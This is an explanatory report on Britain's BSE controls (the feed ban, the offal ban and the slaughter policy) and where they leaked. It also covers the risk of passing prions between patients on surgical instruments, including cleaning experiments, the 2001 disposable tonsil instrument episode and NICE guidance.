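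Prusiner calls scrapie and BSE the same disease in two species, but he notes that sheep and cattle have slightly different PrP and that most scrapie strains seem to differ from the BSE strain. Both differences affect which animals a prion can infect. So the ministry could have been right that the two diseases were closely related and still wrong about whether BSE could infect people who ate beef.

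In 1990, domestic cats were catching BSE from their food, although cats do not catch scrapie. BSE therefore had a different range of hosts from scrapie, as the 1987 experiments had suggested it might. This did not show that people could catch BSE, but officials could no longer treat two centuries of people safely eating lamb as good evidence that beef was safe.

A rough calculation shows how much this should have changed their minds. Suppose an official in 1989 was 95 per cent sure that BSE had kept scrapie's range of hosts and was therefore harmless to people. If it had not, he thought there was a one in five chance that it could infect them. His overall estimate of the risk was then 0.05 × 0.2, or one in a hundred. The cat cases ruled out the reassuring possibility, which raised his estimate twentyfold to one in five. The starting figures are invented, but anyone who was confident mainly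 because of scrapie should have raised their estimate a lot. At one in five, a control costing £10 million is worthwhile if it would prevent 50 deaths should BSE prove able to infect people. Ministers might still have rejected slaughtering the herd, but they had much more reason to reconsider the cheaper measures they had put aside.

Over the years, similar diseases appeared in other animals that had eaten contaminated feed. Brown's list includes antelopes such as kudu and eland, several big cats, lemurs and rhesus monkeys. Pigs seem unable to catch BSE by eating infected material, and dogs and chickens appear to resist it altogether. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from what was known about scrapie.

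Even after doctors identified variant CJD, some scientists, including Prusiner at first, doubted that BSE had reached people. Studies of mice engineered to make cattle PrP did most to change his mind. The mice fell ill about 250 days after an injection of prions, and the disease looked the same whether the prions came from cattle with BSE or from people with variant CJD.

### What the three controls covered

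The ministry announced the feed ban on 20 June 1988, the day Southwood's committee first met. The ban prohibited feeding protein from ruminants (animals that chew the cud, such as cattle and sheep) to other ruminants. It dealt with a known cause, because investigators had by then confirmed that feed was the main way cattle caught the disease.

In the late 1970s, renderers switched from processing carcasses in batches to a continuous process, which may have heated some material too little. They also stopped using solvents and steam to extract the last of the fat. Experiments suggest that neither change had much effect alone, but Brown thinks the two together may have helped the agent survive. In 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended minimum processing standards for the industry because it worried about recycling disease through feed. The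 Conservative government that took office that year withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary and too restrictive. Nobody knew whether those standards would have prevented the epidemic.

Under the ban, renderers could still sell the same protein for pigs and poultry. Officials had considered banning it for all farm animals, but pigs and poultry ate most of the animal protein the industry produced, so a full ban would have taken away its main market. That June, Keith Meldrum, the Chief Veterinary Officer, privately acknowledged to a colleague that pig feed might contain the agent and that it was unknown whether pigs could become infected.

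The ban did not apply to exports either. British sales of meat and bone meal to other European Community countries rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989. That summer the European Commission asked Britain to stop exporting it, and Britain refused. The Netherlands and some other countries banned British meal, but Portugal did so only much later. Europe-wide rules against feeding the meal to ruminants came in 1994. The controls that protected British cattle did little for cattle abroad, and the surplus meal helped spread BSE to other countries.

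The slaughter policy of 1988 took visibly sick cattle out of both human food and animal feed and paid farmers for them. Compensation mattered because a farmer who received nothing for a sick cow had a strong reason to sell it before anyone looked closely. But the policy could not remove infected cattle that looked healthy. According to one estimate cited by van Zwanenberg and Millstone, between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate about 30,000 cattle that were at least halfway through the average incubation period. That is 25 times the number of visibly sick animals that vets had recorded in the eighteen months before the policy began.

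The offal ban of November 1989 was meant to reduce exposure from these silently infected animals by keeping the brain, spinal cord and certain other offal of cattle out of human food, whether or not the animal looked healthy. Southwood's committee had reported nine months earlier and had not asked for a ban on offal from all cattle. Ministers acted after learning that one of the government's own advisers had privately recommended a similar ban to the pet food industry, and that makers of pet food and meat products had told the ministry they would stop using the offal anyway. Ministers did not want private companies to act before they did. The companies' readiness to act suggests that the ban would not cost them much.

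Nobody had yet measured which cattle organs carried the agent, so officials had to infer it from scrapie and similar diseases. Those diseases suggested that infection went well beyond the tissues the ministry banned. The ministry chose tissues that slaughterhouses could remove easily and that had the lowest commercial value. The ban left out lymph nodes and the nerves running through the meat, which were almost certainly highly infectious but impractical to remove completely. It also left out the liver, which probably contained lower levels of infectivity but could be sold.

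A regulator who wanted only to protect consumers might also have banned the brain and spinal cord first. With a limited budget, it makes sense to start with tissues that carry a lot of infection and cost little to discard, and these two were obvious choices by analogy with other prion diseases. But choosing tissues this way left a known danger in the food, and the next step was to find out how large it was.

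The ban also exempted calves under six months old. Slaughterhouses did not usually split calf carcasses, so removing the spinal cord would have added to the cost. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the exemption was sensible only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves. Scrapie was known to pass from ewes to lambs, and the ministry did not begin funding research on whether BSE spread this way in cattle until 1989. In the ministry's favour, the agent takes years to build up, so even a calf born with BSE would probably have carried little of it. Still, the exemption seems inconsistent with the ministry's main argument, which relied on scrapie as evidence that beef was safe, because officials disregarded the evidence from scrapie that calves might be infected.

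### How infection got through

Cattle feed and pig feed were made from many of the same raw materials, and for about six years after the ban, protein meant for pigs and poultry got into cattle feed. Meldrum had gambled on whether pigs would fall ill, and it turned out that they do not catch BSE from feed. The danger was instead that the trade in pig feed kept infected protein in circulation, so it could get back into cattle feed. To see this, an official also had to ask whether the industry could keep the two kinds of feed apart.

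A partial ban can still end an epidemic, though it may take a long time. Suppose each infected animal infects an average of *r* others. If *r* is below one, the disease eventually dies out, and a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) cases, including itself. That is 1.25 cases when *r* is 0.2, and 10 when *r* is 0.9. Each further round of infection adds about five years. So a leak in the ban that is too small to sustain BSE indefinitely could still add thousands of cases and prolong the epidemic by many years.

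The feed ban largely worked. Recorded cases reached 37,280 in 1992 and then fell, about when one would expect if most infection had stopped in 1988. In 2004 there were 612, a drop of more than 98 per cent. But the 2004 cases are also evidence that the ban did not stop all infection. A cow infected before the ban would have been at least sixteen years old by then, and few dairy cows live that long, so nearly all of the 612 must have been infected after it, from feed or perhaps from their mothers. Prusiner credits a strict ban in 1996 with finally bringing the disease under control.

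Canada had a similar problem a decade later. It banned feeding ruminant protein to ruminants in 1997, but some farmers continued to give leftover feed to newborn calves. A ban on selling contaminated feed leaves existing stocks on farms unless someone collects them. The cow found with BSE in Alberta in 2003 and the Canadian-born cow found in Washington state that December had both been born in 1997, just before the ban took effect.

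Slaughterhouses were another weak point. The offal ban was the main protection against infected cattle that looked healthy. In 1995, more than five years after the ban began, officers made unannounced visits to British slaughterhouses and found that 48 per cent were breaking its rules. A breach could be large or small, so this figure does not measure how much banned tissue was reaching people.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone blame part of this on the ministry's reassurances, including its insistence that the science did not require the ban. Removing the whole spinal cord from hundreds of carcasses a day is tedious, and workers will not take much trouble over a task they think is for show.

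### Were the controls precautionary?

Many BSE policymakers, including Gummer, later described their approach as ultra-precautionary. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone reply that it was not precautionary at all. They think its main aim was to protect the food industry's short-term profits and limit public spending.

The government adopted the slaughter policy and the offal ban before anyone had proof that BSE could harm people, so policy-makers can reasonably call both measures precautionary in the usual sense. The feed ban was only partly precautionary, because scientists had already established the harm to cattle that it prevented, while its benefit to people was still hypothetical.

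Van Zwanenberg and Millstone expect more of a precautionary government. They think it would have admitted how little anyone knew, discussed the costs and benefits of different options in public, paid for research that might bring bad news, and taken responsibility for food safety away from the ministry that promoted farming. The British approach fell short of that standard. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "precautionary" describes when a measure is taken or the whole way a government deals with a hazard.

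The record also partly supports their claim about motives. The exemption for pigs and poultry protected renderers, the exemption for calves saved abattoirs money, and the offal ban came only after companies were prepared to act. But every control on an uncertain hazard involves some judgement about cost, and choosing a cheaper option does not prove that officials cared only about industry. Brown is more forgiving of governments in general. He writes that rules against a hypothetical danger do immediate and real damage to the businesses they cover, so those businesses will understandably resist until the data are undeniable. He doubts that the lessons of BSE will make such decisions easier next time.

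The Phillips inquiry thought the measures were generally sensible, but found some of them badly designed as well as late or poorly enforced. It was reluctant to say whether they were proportionate to the risk. One of its general lessons was that uncertainty can justify action. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone complain that the inquiry did not explain in any of its 160 lessons what precaution should mean in practice for making policy or planning research.

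Those findings about design and enforcement matter more than the label. Officials who called the offal ban ultra-precautionary meant that it went further than the science required. The phrase made the ban sound generous, but it also implied to slaughterhouses that little would go wrong if they ignored it. If the ministry had described the ban as the main defence against infection that no test could detect, it would have had good reason to check at once whether slaughterhouses were obeying it.

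### Checks that would have found the leaks sooner

Counts of sick cattle and sick people could show whether the controls worked, but only years later. The average incubation period in cattle was five years, so most animals infected in 1989 by feed that got past the controls would fall ill around 1994. Human cases would take even longer to appear. If officials relied on these counts to detect a failed control, animals would keep eating contaminated feed in the meantime.

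Investigators could have learned more from the same cases by looking at the cows' dates of birth. If the feed ban was working, a cow born well after June 1988 should not have caught BSE from feed. The first such cow to fall ill was a warning, even while the total number of cases was still rising because of earlier infections. It could mean that contaminated feed was still reaching calves or that cows were passing the disease on at birth, and investigators could have traced her feed and tested her mother to find out which. This check took little extra work, but it still depended on waiting for an animal to become ill.

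Inspecting feed mills would have been much quicker. Without knowing how prions work, inspectors could have checked whether a mill ran pig feed and cattle feed through the same equipment, and how well it cleaned the equipment in between. Testing samples of finished cattle feed could have shown whether it contained animal remains. An experiment in which calves ate smaller and smaller amounts of infected brain would have shown how clean the feed had to be. Such an experiment takes years, so it should have started when the ban began.

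Abattoirs were easier still to check. If the failure rate in 1990 was anything like the 48 per cent found in 1995, unannounced visits to just five randomly chosen abattoirs would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that was breaking the rules:

1 − 0.52⁵ ≈ 0.96

Ten visits would have made it almost certain. Inspectors could have made these visits within weeks of the ban. They would have learned that the ministry could not assume compliance, though so few visits would not have given them the exact failure rate. The visits had to be unannounced, because a manager who knows when an inspector is coming can make sure that staff do the job properly that day.

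The random survey of cattle brains that the ministry did not run could also have helped officials check whether the feed ban was working. If one animal in a thousand had visible signs of infection in its brain, a sample of 3,000 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A larger survey could have compared cattle born before and after the ban, at the same age. If infection was only a tenth as common in the younger group, officials would have known that the ban was stopping about nine tenths of it, without waiting for the animals to develop symptoms. Examining brains would have missed animals in the early stages of infection, so the survey would have underestimated how many infected cattle people were eating. The undercount would probably have been large, since Prusiner cites models suggesting that 1.9 million cattle were infected without anyone noticing, about ten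 for every recorded case.

Prusiner argues that "the only rational strategy is to test all cattle" entering the food supply, because feed bans cannot prevent prions from arising spontaneously. Nobody could have done this in 1988, when the only way to confirm BSE was to examine the brain. Even better tests would miss some infected animals in the early stages of the disease, so abattoirs would still have to remove the most dangerous tissues. Universal testing would work best as a further check on the other controls.

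It also matters whether a check happens before or after the product leaves. A Canadian abattoir slaughtered the Alberta cow in January 2003, but officials did not test her remains until April. By then a company had turned the carcass into pet food and exported it to the United States. The American cow's brain tested positive that December, after her meat had reached shops. Each test showed that BSE was present in the country, but came too late to protect anyone who had already bought the meat.

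The North American rules that followed on both sides of the border barred producers from selling mechanically recovered meat unless sensitive tests had shown that it contained no nervous tissue. This was better than Britain's approach in 1989, when the ministry kept quiet about the danger from recovered meat to avoid questions about tissues outside the offal ban, and the meat stayed on sale.

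## Cleaning surgical instruments when ordinary sterilisation fails

Hospitals could pass prions between patients on surgical instruments, much as feed mills passed them from dead cattle to live ones. A surgeon may use one pair of forceps on hundreds of people, with washing and steam sterilisation after each use. These methods reliably remove or kill bacteria and viruses, but prions can survive them. Some infected patients have no symptoms, so a hospital can't identify every contaminated instrument and set it aside.

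### Why prions survive steam

An autoclave is a pressurised chamber that surrounds instruments with steam, usually at 121 °C or 134 °C. The steam condenses on the metal and releases heat, which unfolds microbes' proteins and damages their genetic material. A bacterium needs thousands of working proteins, so it dies long before the heat destroys them all. A prion has no genes to damage and no life processes to stop, so steam can inactivate it only by breaking up its unusually stable shape. Edgeworth, Sicilia and colleagues (2011) point out in *A standardized comparison of commercially available prion decontamination reagents* that radiation and formalin, which hospitals have used on instruments that cannot go in an autoclave, do not reliably destroy prions either.

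Prions also stick to steel. Animals have caught prion disease from wires that touched infected tissue only briefly. Edgeworth's team left contaminated wires in a salt solution for an hour and detected no drop in infectivity.

Instruments are harder to decontaminate once they have dried, because tissue sets hard on the metal and shields the prions underneath from water, detergent and steam. Chemicals that preserve tissue, such as formaldehyde, can also protect prions. They lock proteins in place, which kills a microbe but may leave a prion in its dangerous shape. As Chief Medical Officer, Donaldson (2003) told the health secretary in a memo, *Variant CJD and Surgical Instruments*, that some English hospitals were still letting instruments dry out before cleaning them. He also reported that tests had found gross protein contamination on a significant minority of cleaned instruments that were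 ready for the operating theatre.

### Patients infected by instruments

In the 1970s, doctors in Zürich put electrodes into the brain of a patient with CJD to record its electrical activity. Staff sterilised the electrodes with alcohol and formaldehyde vapour, which *Five Questions on Prion Diseases* describes as reliable against bacteria and viruses. Doctors then used them on two young people with epilepsy, who both developed CJD and died.

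Christoph Bernoulli, a doctor in Zürich, recognised the connection and asked researchers at the US National Institutes of Health to test the electrodes. The researchers implanted pieces in a chimpanzee's frontal lobe, and the animal developed the disease. According to *Kuru*, a memoir of that research group, this result removed any doubt that conventional cleaning and sterilisation had failed.

No other instrument case has such strong proof. In the others, investigators have mostly had to rely on evidence that surgeons used the same instruments on someone with CJD and then on a patient who later fell ill.

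Hospitals have infected far more people with material taken from the dead. Doctors once treated short children with growth hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of cadavers, and surgeons patched the lining of the brain with dura mater, the tough membrane that surrounds it, also from cadavers. Brown, Brandel and colleagues (2012), in *Iatrogenic Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease, Final Assessment*, counted the known cases worldwide:

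| Source of infection | Cases | Average time to illness (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Dura mater grafts | 228 | 12 years (1.3–30) |
| Growth hormone | 226 | 17 years (5–42) |
| Neurosurgical instruments | 4 | 1.4 years (1–2.3) |
| Gonadotropin, another pituitary hormone | 4 | 13.5 years (12–16) |
| Red blood cells | 3 | 6.5, 7.8 and 8.3 years |
| Brain electrodes | 2 | 1.3 and 1.7 years |
| Corneal transplants | 2 | 1.5 and 27 years |

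Instruments and electrodes account for 6 of the 469 cases, or just over 1 per cent. A contaminated batch of hormone could reach many children, who received injections over several years. All 119 victims in France were among the 1,170 patients treated during one 20-month period, so about one in ten of that group developed the disease. American producers added a purification step in 1977, and Brown and colleagues found no CJD in anyone who started treatment afterwards. So processing could make a product much safer even when nobody could test it for prions.

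García López, Ruiz-Tovar and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of transmission of sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease by surgical procedures*, count seven possible transmissions by neurosurgical equipment. Six date from 1974 or earlier. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has pointed out that these six occurred before hospitals routinely used today's sterilisation procedures, as Relias Media's *The horror* reports. The seventh dates from 1992, and the evidence for it is weaker, because the drill had a disposable tip and nobody could confirm that a reused part had touched the brain.

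### Experiments with steel wires

Researchers compare cleaning methods using short pieces of steel wire contaminated with prions. After cleaning the wires, they can implant them in animals' brains or grow cells on them, and count how many animals or cells become infected. In *Quantitative Detection and Biological Propagation of Scrapie Seeding Activity In Vitro*, for example, researchers contaminated 5 mm lengths of wire, each a quarter of a millimetre thick, by shaking them for two hours in ground-up brain from infected hamsters.

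For comparison, researchers dip other wires in increasingly dilute brain tissue and leave them uncleaned. If a cleaned wire is only as infectious as one dipped in tissue a thousand times more dilute, the cleaning has achieved a three-log reduction, meaning that a thousandth of the infectivity remains. An experiment cannot demonstrate a bigger reduction than its test can measure. Edgeworth and colleagues found that a 5 mm wire held at most about 300,000 doses, each big enough to kill half the mice that received it. A mouse test could therefore show a reduction of at most about 5.5 logs. Their more sensitive cell test could show about 8.

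That cell test needed a mouse strain of prion, because nobody had found cells in which variant CJD prions would multiply well enough. Before relying on it, they checked that an enzyme that digests protein did not break down the mouse strain unusually easily. It proved tougher than variant CJD, which was reassuring for tests of enzyme cleaners, though it does not guarantee that the two respond alike to heat or alkali. *Correlation between Bioassay and Protein Misfolding Cyclic Amplification* tested variant CJD itself, on wires implanted in mice engineered to be susceptible to it. The table sets the two groups of results side by side:

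| Treatment | Mouse prions, tested on cells | Variant CJD prions, tested in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Steam at 121 °C | not tested | 2 of 8 mice fell ill |
| Steam at 134 °C | 5% of infectivity left (1.3 logs removed) | no mice fell ill |
| Weak sodium hydroxide (0.1 mol/l) | not tested | 1 of 10 mice fell ill |
| Strong sodium hydroxide (1–2 mol/l) | none detected (at least 8 logs removed) | no mice fell ill |
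| Bleach (20,000 parts per million) | not tested | no mice fell ill |
| HAMO 100 PID, an alkaline detergent | 13% left at the recommended strength (0.9 logs removed) | not tested |
| Rely+On PI, an enzyme cleaner | none detected (at least 8 logs removed) | not tested |

The two studies got different results for steam at 134 °C, which the World Health Organization recommended for 18 minutes against prions. Edgeworth and colleagues found that it left 5 per cent of the infectivity, and they cite earlier work in which that much still infected mice. The variant CJD experiment had no infections. The strains may differ in heat resistance, and how well steam reaches each surface varies between loads. Tests on small groups of animals can also miss a partial failure. If none of ten mice falls ill, the true infection rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

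The prion strain can also affect how well a treatment works on steel. In *Resistance of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Prions to Inactivation*, researchers treated contaminated wires with an acidic detergent for half an hour. Of the mice that then received the wires, 73 per cent fell ill when the wires carried a mouse-adapted strain of BSE, compared with 42 per cent when they carried BSE taken directly from cattle. A hospital cannot know which strain, if any, its next patient carries, so it needs a method with a wide safety margin.

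Strong alkali and bleach are effective enough against prions, but they corrode soft metals and damage rubber and plastic, and the alkali is dangerous to handle. Brown and colleagues describe the most trusted laboratory method as an hour in undiluted bleach or sodium hydroxide followed by 20 minutes in a high-pressure autoclave. Robust steel tools can withstand this, but endoscopes and electrodes cannot. Some gentler disinfectants do not work on prions. *Rapid and Highly Sensitive Detection of Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Abnormal Prion Protein* classes an hour in peracetic acid as ineffective, along with plain water.

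Enzyme cleaners looked like a way round this problem. Rely+On PI left no infectivity that the cell test could detect, and no mouse fell ill in the 250 days after receiving a wire cleaned with it. Another product, Prionzyme, did equally well, but its manufacturer told users to dissolve it in strong sodium hydroxide, which was just as effective without the enzyme. Manufacturers all said their products removed prions, but they had tested them on different strains and materials, so hospitals could not compare their claims.

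NICE, the public body that advises the health service in England on which treatments work and are worth their cost, published *Patient safety and reduction of risk of transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD)* in 2006. Its advisers then expected an effective way of removing prions to be in wide use within five years, but in 2020 its advisers were still calling for research into cost-effective methods. A cleaner that works on a short straight wire also has to work inside hinges and narrow tubes, work in a hospital's own washing machines, and be affordable.

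### What three logs and six logs leave behind

Scientists measure infectivity in ID₅₀ units. One ID₅₀ is the dose that gives the recipient a 50 per cent chance of infection. NICE's *Reducing the risk of transmission of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD) from surgical instruments* (2020) gives 100 million ID₅₀ as a possible figure for one gram of infected brain. If that figure is right, a hundredth of a microgram of this tissue placed in another person's brain would give them a 50 per cent chance of infection.

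Suppose an instrument comes out of an operation with one milligram of infected brain on it, carrying 100,000 ID₅₀. A three-log process leaves 100 of them and a six-log process leaves a tenth of one. Suppose also that the next patient's brain is exposed to 1 per cent of whatever remains. If each infectious unit acts independently, a dose of *D* ID₅₀ infects with probability

*P* = 1 − 2⁻ᴰ

After a three-log reduction, the next patient receives one ID₅₀ and has a 50 per cent chance of infection. After a six-log reduction, the dose is a thousandth of an ID₅₀ and the chance is about 1 in 1,400.

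Washing the instrument again after each operation ought to help. If every wash removes another three logs, the risk nearly vanishes after the first patient. But the prions that survive the first wash are likely to be the ones stuck most firmly to the steel or buried under dried tissue, and the second wash may not shift many of them. The last two columns below assume that every wash after the first removes only half of what is left:

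| Next patients, in order | Three logs every time | Three logs, then half each time | Six logs, then half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 50% | 0.07% |
| 2nd | 0.07% | 29% | 0.03% |
| 3rd | 0.00007% | 16% | 0.02% |
| 5th | almost nil | 4% | 0.004% |
| 10th | almost nil | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Across all later patients, a contaminated instrument would cause an average of 0.5 infections if every wash works equally well, and 1.1 if each later wash removes only half of what remains. With a six-log first wash, the average falls to about one infection per 700 contaminated instruments, even if the later washes are poor. The milligram, the 1 per cent and the halving are invented for the example, and a real instrument might carry much less. But the example shows why the first wash matters so much, and why a hospital cannot assume that repeated washing has made an instrument safe.

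It also explains why hospitals wash instruments before sterilising them. On the wires, steam alone removed little more than one log of mouse prions. If washing first removes two logs and steam works as well on what remains, together they remove more than three.

### A hospital's choices, in order

Before an operation, staff can ask whether the patient has CJD or a particular risk of it, for instance from treatment with growth hormone taken from cadavers. If the answer is yes, or if staff cannot find out, separate official rules apply. Asking takes almost no effort, but it cannot identify people who are infected without symptoms and have no known risk, or patients whose doctors have not yet diagnosed the disease.

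Ireland's first patient with variant CJD had an endoscopy while doctors were investigating her unsteadiness, and staff could not tell which of five endoscopes they had used on her. By the time doctors suspected the disease, staff had used the five on almost 50 other people. According to *Reflections on a long career in Neuropathology* (2026), the hospital decided to destroy all five and warn those people.

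Better records would have narrowed this down to one endoscope, and fewer people would have been frightened. Hospitals therefore try to keep each set of instruments together. If staff move a pair of forceps from one tray to another, they may spread contamination to a different group of patients, and investigators may be unable to trace all of those patients. An extra instrument that a surgeon asks for during an operation carries the same risk, and NICE says it must stay with the set it has joined.

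If an instrument has touched the brain, spinal cord or back of the eye, staff should keep it moist and apart from the others after the operation until they clean it. Moisture prevents tissue from drying on the steel, which makes every later step work better.

If a patient might have CJD, the hospital can wash the instruments and quarantine them until the diagnosis is clear. The UK government's *Annex E* (2016) also allowed hospitals to keep instruments for use only on the same patient, if that patient had CJD or an increased risk of it. Quarantine keeps staff from destroying expensive equipment over a mistaken suspicion, but it works only if someone suspects CJD in time. If doctors confirm CJD, destroying the instruments removes any further risk from them, but it doesn't protect people already exposed. According to the UK government (2015), those people may need to know that their risk has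 gone up.

A hospital can avoid the problem of cleaning instruments by using new ones for each patient and throwing them away afterwards. This is the only option that completely rules out transmission between patients. England tried it in 2001 for one of its most common operations.

### Disposable tonsil instruments

In variant CJD, unlike the common form of the disease, prions are found in the tonsils and other lymphoid tissue as well as the brain. Surgeons were removing tonsils from tens of thousands of people a year, many of them children, and nobody knew how many of them were infected without symptoms. SEAC, the official advisory committee on BSE, advised the government to consider single-use instruments for tonsil and adenoid surgery "provided patient safety would not be compromised", according to Hansard (2002).

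The Department of Health introduced them in January 2001. Just Food put the cost at about £25 million a year, alongside the £200 million the government was spending to improve sterilisation. Instruments were in short supply at first, and a hospital in Plymouth cancelled operations while it waited for them. The number of people waiting more than 18 months for tonsil or adenoid surgery reached 206 in July, but fell to eight by November as supplies improved.

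The department had taken some care in choosing instruments. David Lammy, a health minister, explained in Hansard (2002) that buyers inspected samples and then asked randomly chosen surgeons to try the short-listed products in operations and fill in a form. That might reveal an instrument that was awkward to use, but a small trial could not reliably show whether it caused more bleeding. If new instruments raised the bleeding rate from 3 per cent to 4.5 per cent, investigators would need about 2,500 operations with each type to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

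Surgeons began reporting problems in April. The Medical Devices Agency, which regulated the instruments, eventually counted 125 reports about unpowered instruments, 108 of them from before December 2001. It counted another 24 about diathermy instruments, which seal blood vessels with an electric current. Some patients bled so badly that they had to return to hospital, have another operation or receive a transfusion. By June 2002 the agency had received a formal report of one death and knew of a second, which was under investigation. Neither case proved that the instruments were to blame.

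On 14 December 2001 the department told surgeons to go back to reusable instruments. It cited patient safety and said that hospitals had become better at cleaning. The Department of Health, Northern Ireland (2002), noted in a letter that some hospitals had already disposed of their reusable sets and could need considerable time to buy new ones. In England, ministers had no central record of what the discarded instruments were worth (Hansard, 2002).

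The evidence that bleeding increased is mixed, although most accounts treat the increase as established. Surgeons in Northern Ireland saw no rise. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *National Prospective Tonsillectomy Audit* (2005) describes a Scottish review that found no significant increase in late bleeding. In England, bleeding rose from 3.8 per cent of operations in 1995/96 to 6.9 per cent in 2000/01, but most of the rise came before the new instruments arrived. More surgeons began using diathermy over those years, and the audit linked such "hot" techniques to more bleeding.

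The audit collected data on some 40,000 operations in England and Northern Ireland between July 2003 and September 2004 and compared the two types of instrument:

| Technique | Bleeding with reusable instruments | Bleeding with single-use instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Steel instruments, vessels tied or packed | 1.5% of 4,033 | 6.2% of 81 |
| Steel instruments, vessels sealed by diathermy | 2.7% of 10,682 | 4.0% of 675 |
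| Diathermy forceps throughout | 4.6% of 8,878 | 4.9% of 946 |
| Diathermy scissors throughout | 5.4% of 1,957 | 4.3% of 300 |

The fourfold difference in the top row is based on only five patients who bled. If patients in the single-use group had bled at the reusable rate for each technique, 79 of the 2,002 would have bled. The actual number was 91, and chance could easily account for the excess of 12. The difference is concentrated in the operations that relied most on steel instruments, where poor workmanship would matter most. However, few surgeons were still using disposables by then, and the audit did not record who made them, so its figures are a poor guide to how the 2001 instruments performed.

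A Welsh study that Donaldson described is better evidence about quality. Its investigators compared the design, ease of use and consistency between copies of reusable instruments and disposables from six manufacturers. They judged none of the reusable instruments unacceptable, but rejected 19 to 50 per cent of the disposables, depending on the manufacturer. All the instruments carried the safety mark that European law required. The investigators concluded that poor design and inconsistent manufacture had very probably caused the collapse of disposable tonsil surgery across the UK. Comparing several copies of each instrument before the launch would have revealed much of this without harming any patients.

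Wales used the results to write a strict specification, asked surgeons to evaluate the competing products and chose one manufacturer. *What Are the Trends in Tonsillectomy Techniques in Wales* reports that from 2003 a surveillance programme tracked instrument failures and bleeding at 18 hospitals, where surgeons used disposable instruments for all tonsil and adenoid operations. Disposable instruments were therefore workable if a health service chose good ones and kept checking the results.

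In December 2003 Donaldson considered trying disposable instruments again in England. New evidence suggested that tens of thousands of people might be silently infected, and he believed that only disposables could remove the risk completely. But the president of the ear, nose and throat surgeons' association had told him that its members would refuse to go back to them, and manufacturers would not spend much on better instruments until the department said it wanted them. Disposables for 60,000 tonsillectomies a year would have cost £5–10 million, or roughly £80–170 an operation. Donaldson recommended that the department repeat its existing advice to consider disposables where practical, while it worked on buying and training.

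The department had introduced disposable instruments to prevent a theoretical harm, but they may have harmed patients. Hansard (2002) records 41,483 tonsil and adenoid operations in 2000. If disposables caused one extra death in a year with that many operations, they had to prevent more than one fatal infection per 41,483 operations to save lives overall. The true infection rate might have been higher or lower than that, and an infected child might also have passed the disease on through later operations. SEAC had anticipated the problem and made its advice conditional on patient safety, but the department bought the instruments before it had good evidence that they met this condition.

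### The NICE model and current guidance

NICE considered the subject again through a committee that met five times in 2017 and 2018. The committee looked only at operations on the tissues most likely to carry infection: the brain, the spinal cord, the retina and the optic nerve. Researchers at the University of Sheffield reviewed the evidence and updated a model of how many infections each measure would prevent and at what cost.

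Many of the numbers the modellers needed did not exist, so they asked the committee's experts for estimates. They then adjusted the model to fit the number of possible cases of CJD from surgery between 2005 and 2018, when none were reported. Some of their assumptions made the danger look greater, for example that people of every PrP genotype could catch CJD from surgery and that doctors might mistake some cases for other brain diseases.

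Even so, keeping instruments moist was the only measure that clearly paid for itself. It improves cleaning at so little cost that, in the model, it saved money and could also improve health. The committee found that the other measures to reduce future risk, including sets of single-use instruments, did not appear to be worth their cost. It agreed that only single-use instruments could rule out transmission completely, but the model suggested that they would cost hospitals too much for the few infections prevented.

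NICE also dropped the requirement for hospitals to use separate instruments for operations on high-risk tissues in people born after 1996, who had grown up with the food controls in place and were unlikely to have caught BSE from beef. The committee concluded that dropping it would not markedly increase the risk. It kept the rules on moisture and on keeping instrument sets together, and advised surgeons to use rigid endoscopes inside the brain where possible, because these can go in an autoclave.

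This is still the guidance in 2026. NICE has given it a new number, but NICE (2020) records no change to the recommendations.

### How strict should hospitals be?

People who favour strict measures can argue that the disease is always fatal. Nobody can reliably screen patients for it before an operation, ordinary cleaning may leave prions behind, and one infected patient can contaminate instruments that surgeons use on many others. A hospital that relaxes its precautions too soon might not discover the resulting infections for decades. Doctors might also not connect a case of dementia with an operation 20 years earlier, so the true number of surgical infections could be higher than six or seven.

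People who favour relaxing the rules can point out that no transmission by surgical instruments has been well documented since the 1970s, although surgeons have operated on millions of people in that time. Doctors have had far longer to notice such cases than they had had to notice human BSE by 1990. The known victims of contaminated neurosurgical instruments fell ill within about two and a half years, so if modern cleaning often failed in brain surgery, surveillance should have found some cases by now.

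This is good evidence against frequent infections with short incubation periods, but weaker evidence against infections with long ones. Investigators can link an illness to an operation the year before much more easily than to one a generation ago, so the known cases may have short incubation periods because those are the cases people notice. García López and colleagues looked for a hidden effect by pooling studies that compared the surgical histories of people with and without CJD. They found no link with neurosurgery, where the risk should be greatest, and if anything fewer tonsil operations among people with CJD, but they rated the quality of the evidence very low. The one study that looked specifically at surgery more than 20 years before the illness found that people with CJD had about 2.4 times the odds of having had such surgery. No other study had confirmed or refuted that result.

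Given the uncertainty, cheap measures are easier to justify than expensive ones. Keeping instruments moist and sets together is worthwhile even if prions almost never spread in surgery, because both also help prevent ordinary infections. Disposable instruments are harder to justify, since they cost more and a bad one can injure the patient. Strong alkali would ruin some of the equipment. Any argument for these measures has to include the harm they may do. In 2001 such harm appeared within months, while the harm the measure was meant to prevent might have taken decades to appear.

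The balance also changes as the number of infected people falls. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (2025) suggests that policymakers could consider phasing out single-use tonsil instruments where hospitals still use them, provided that hospitals clean and sterilise reusable instruments to a high standard. It notes that Scotland has debated whether it still needs the single-use ones.

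## Estimating a harm that takes decades to appear

How strict hospital precautions against variant CJD need to be depends on how many people carry the infection without symptoms and how many of them will fall ill. In March 1996, when doctors had identified the disease in ten patients, nobody could estimate either number to within a factor of a thousand. The UK has since recorded 178 cases, but scientists still do not know how many people were infected.

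### What the first ten cases could show

A forecaster needs to know how many people are infected and how long they take to fall ill. The number infected depends on how many people ate contaminated food and what dose infects a person. Nobody knew any of this for BSE in humans. Robert Will, who led the team that described the first ten cases, told Prospect that much less than a gram of infected material could infect a young calf, but that researchers would never run the same experiment on people.

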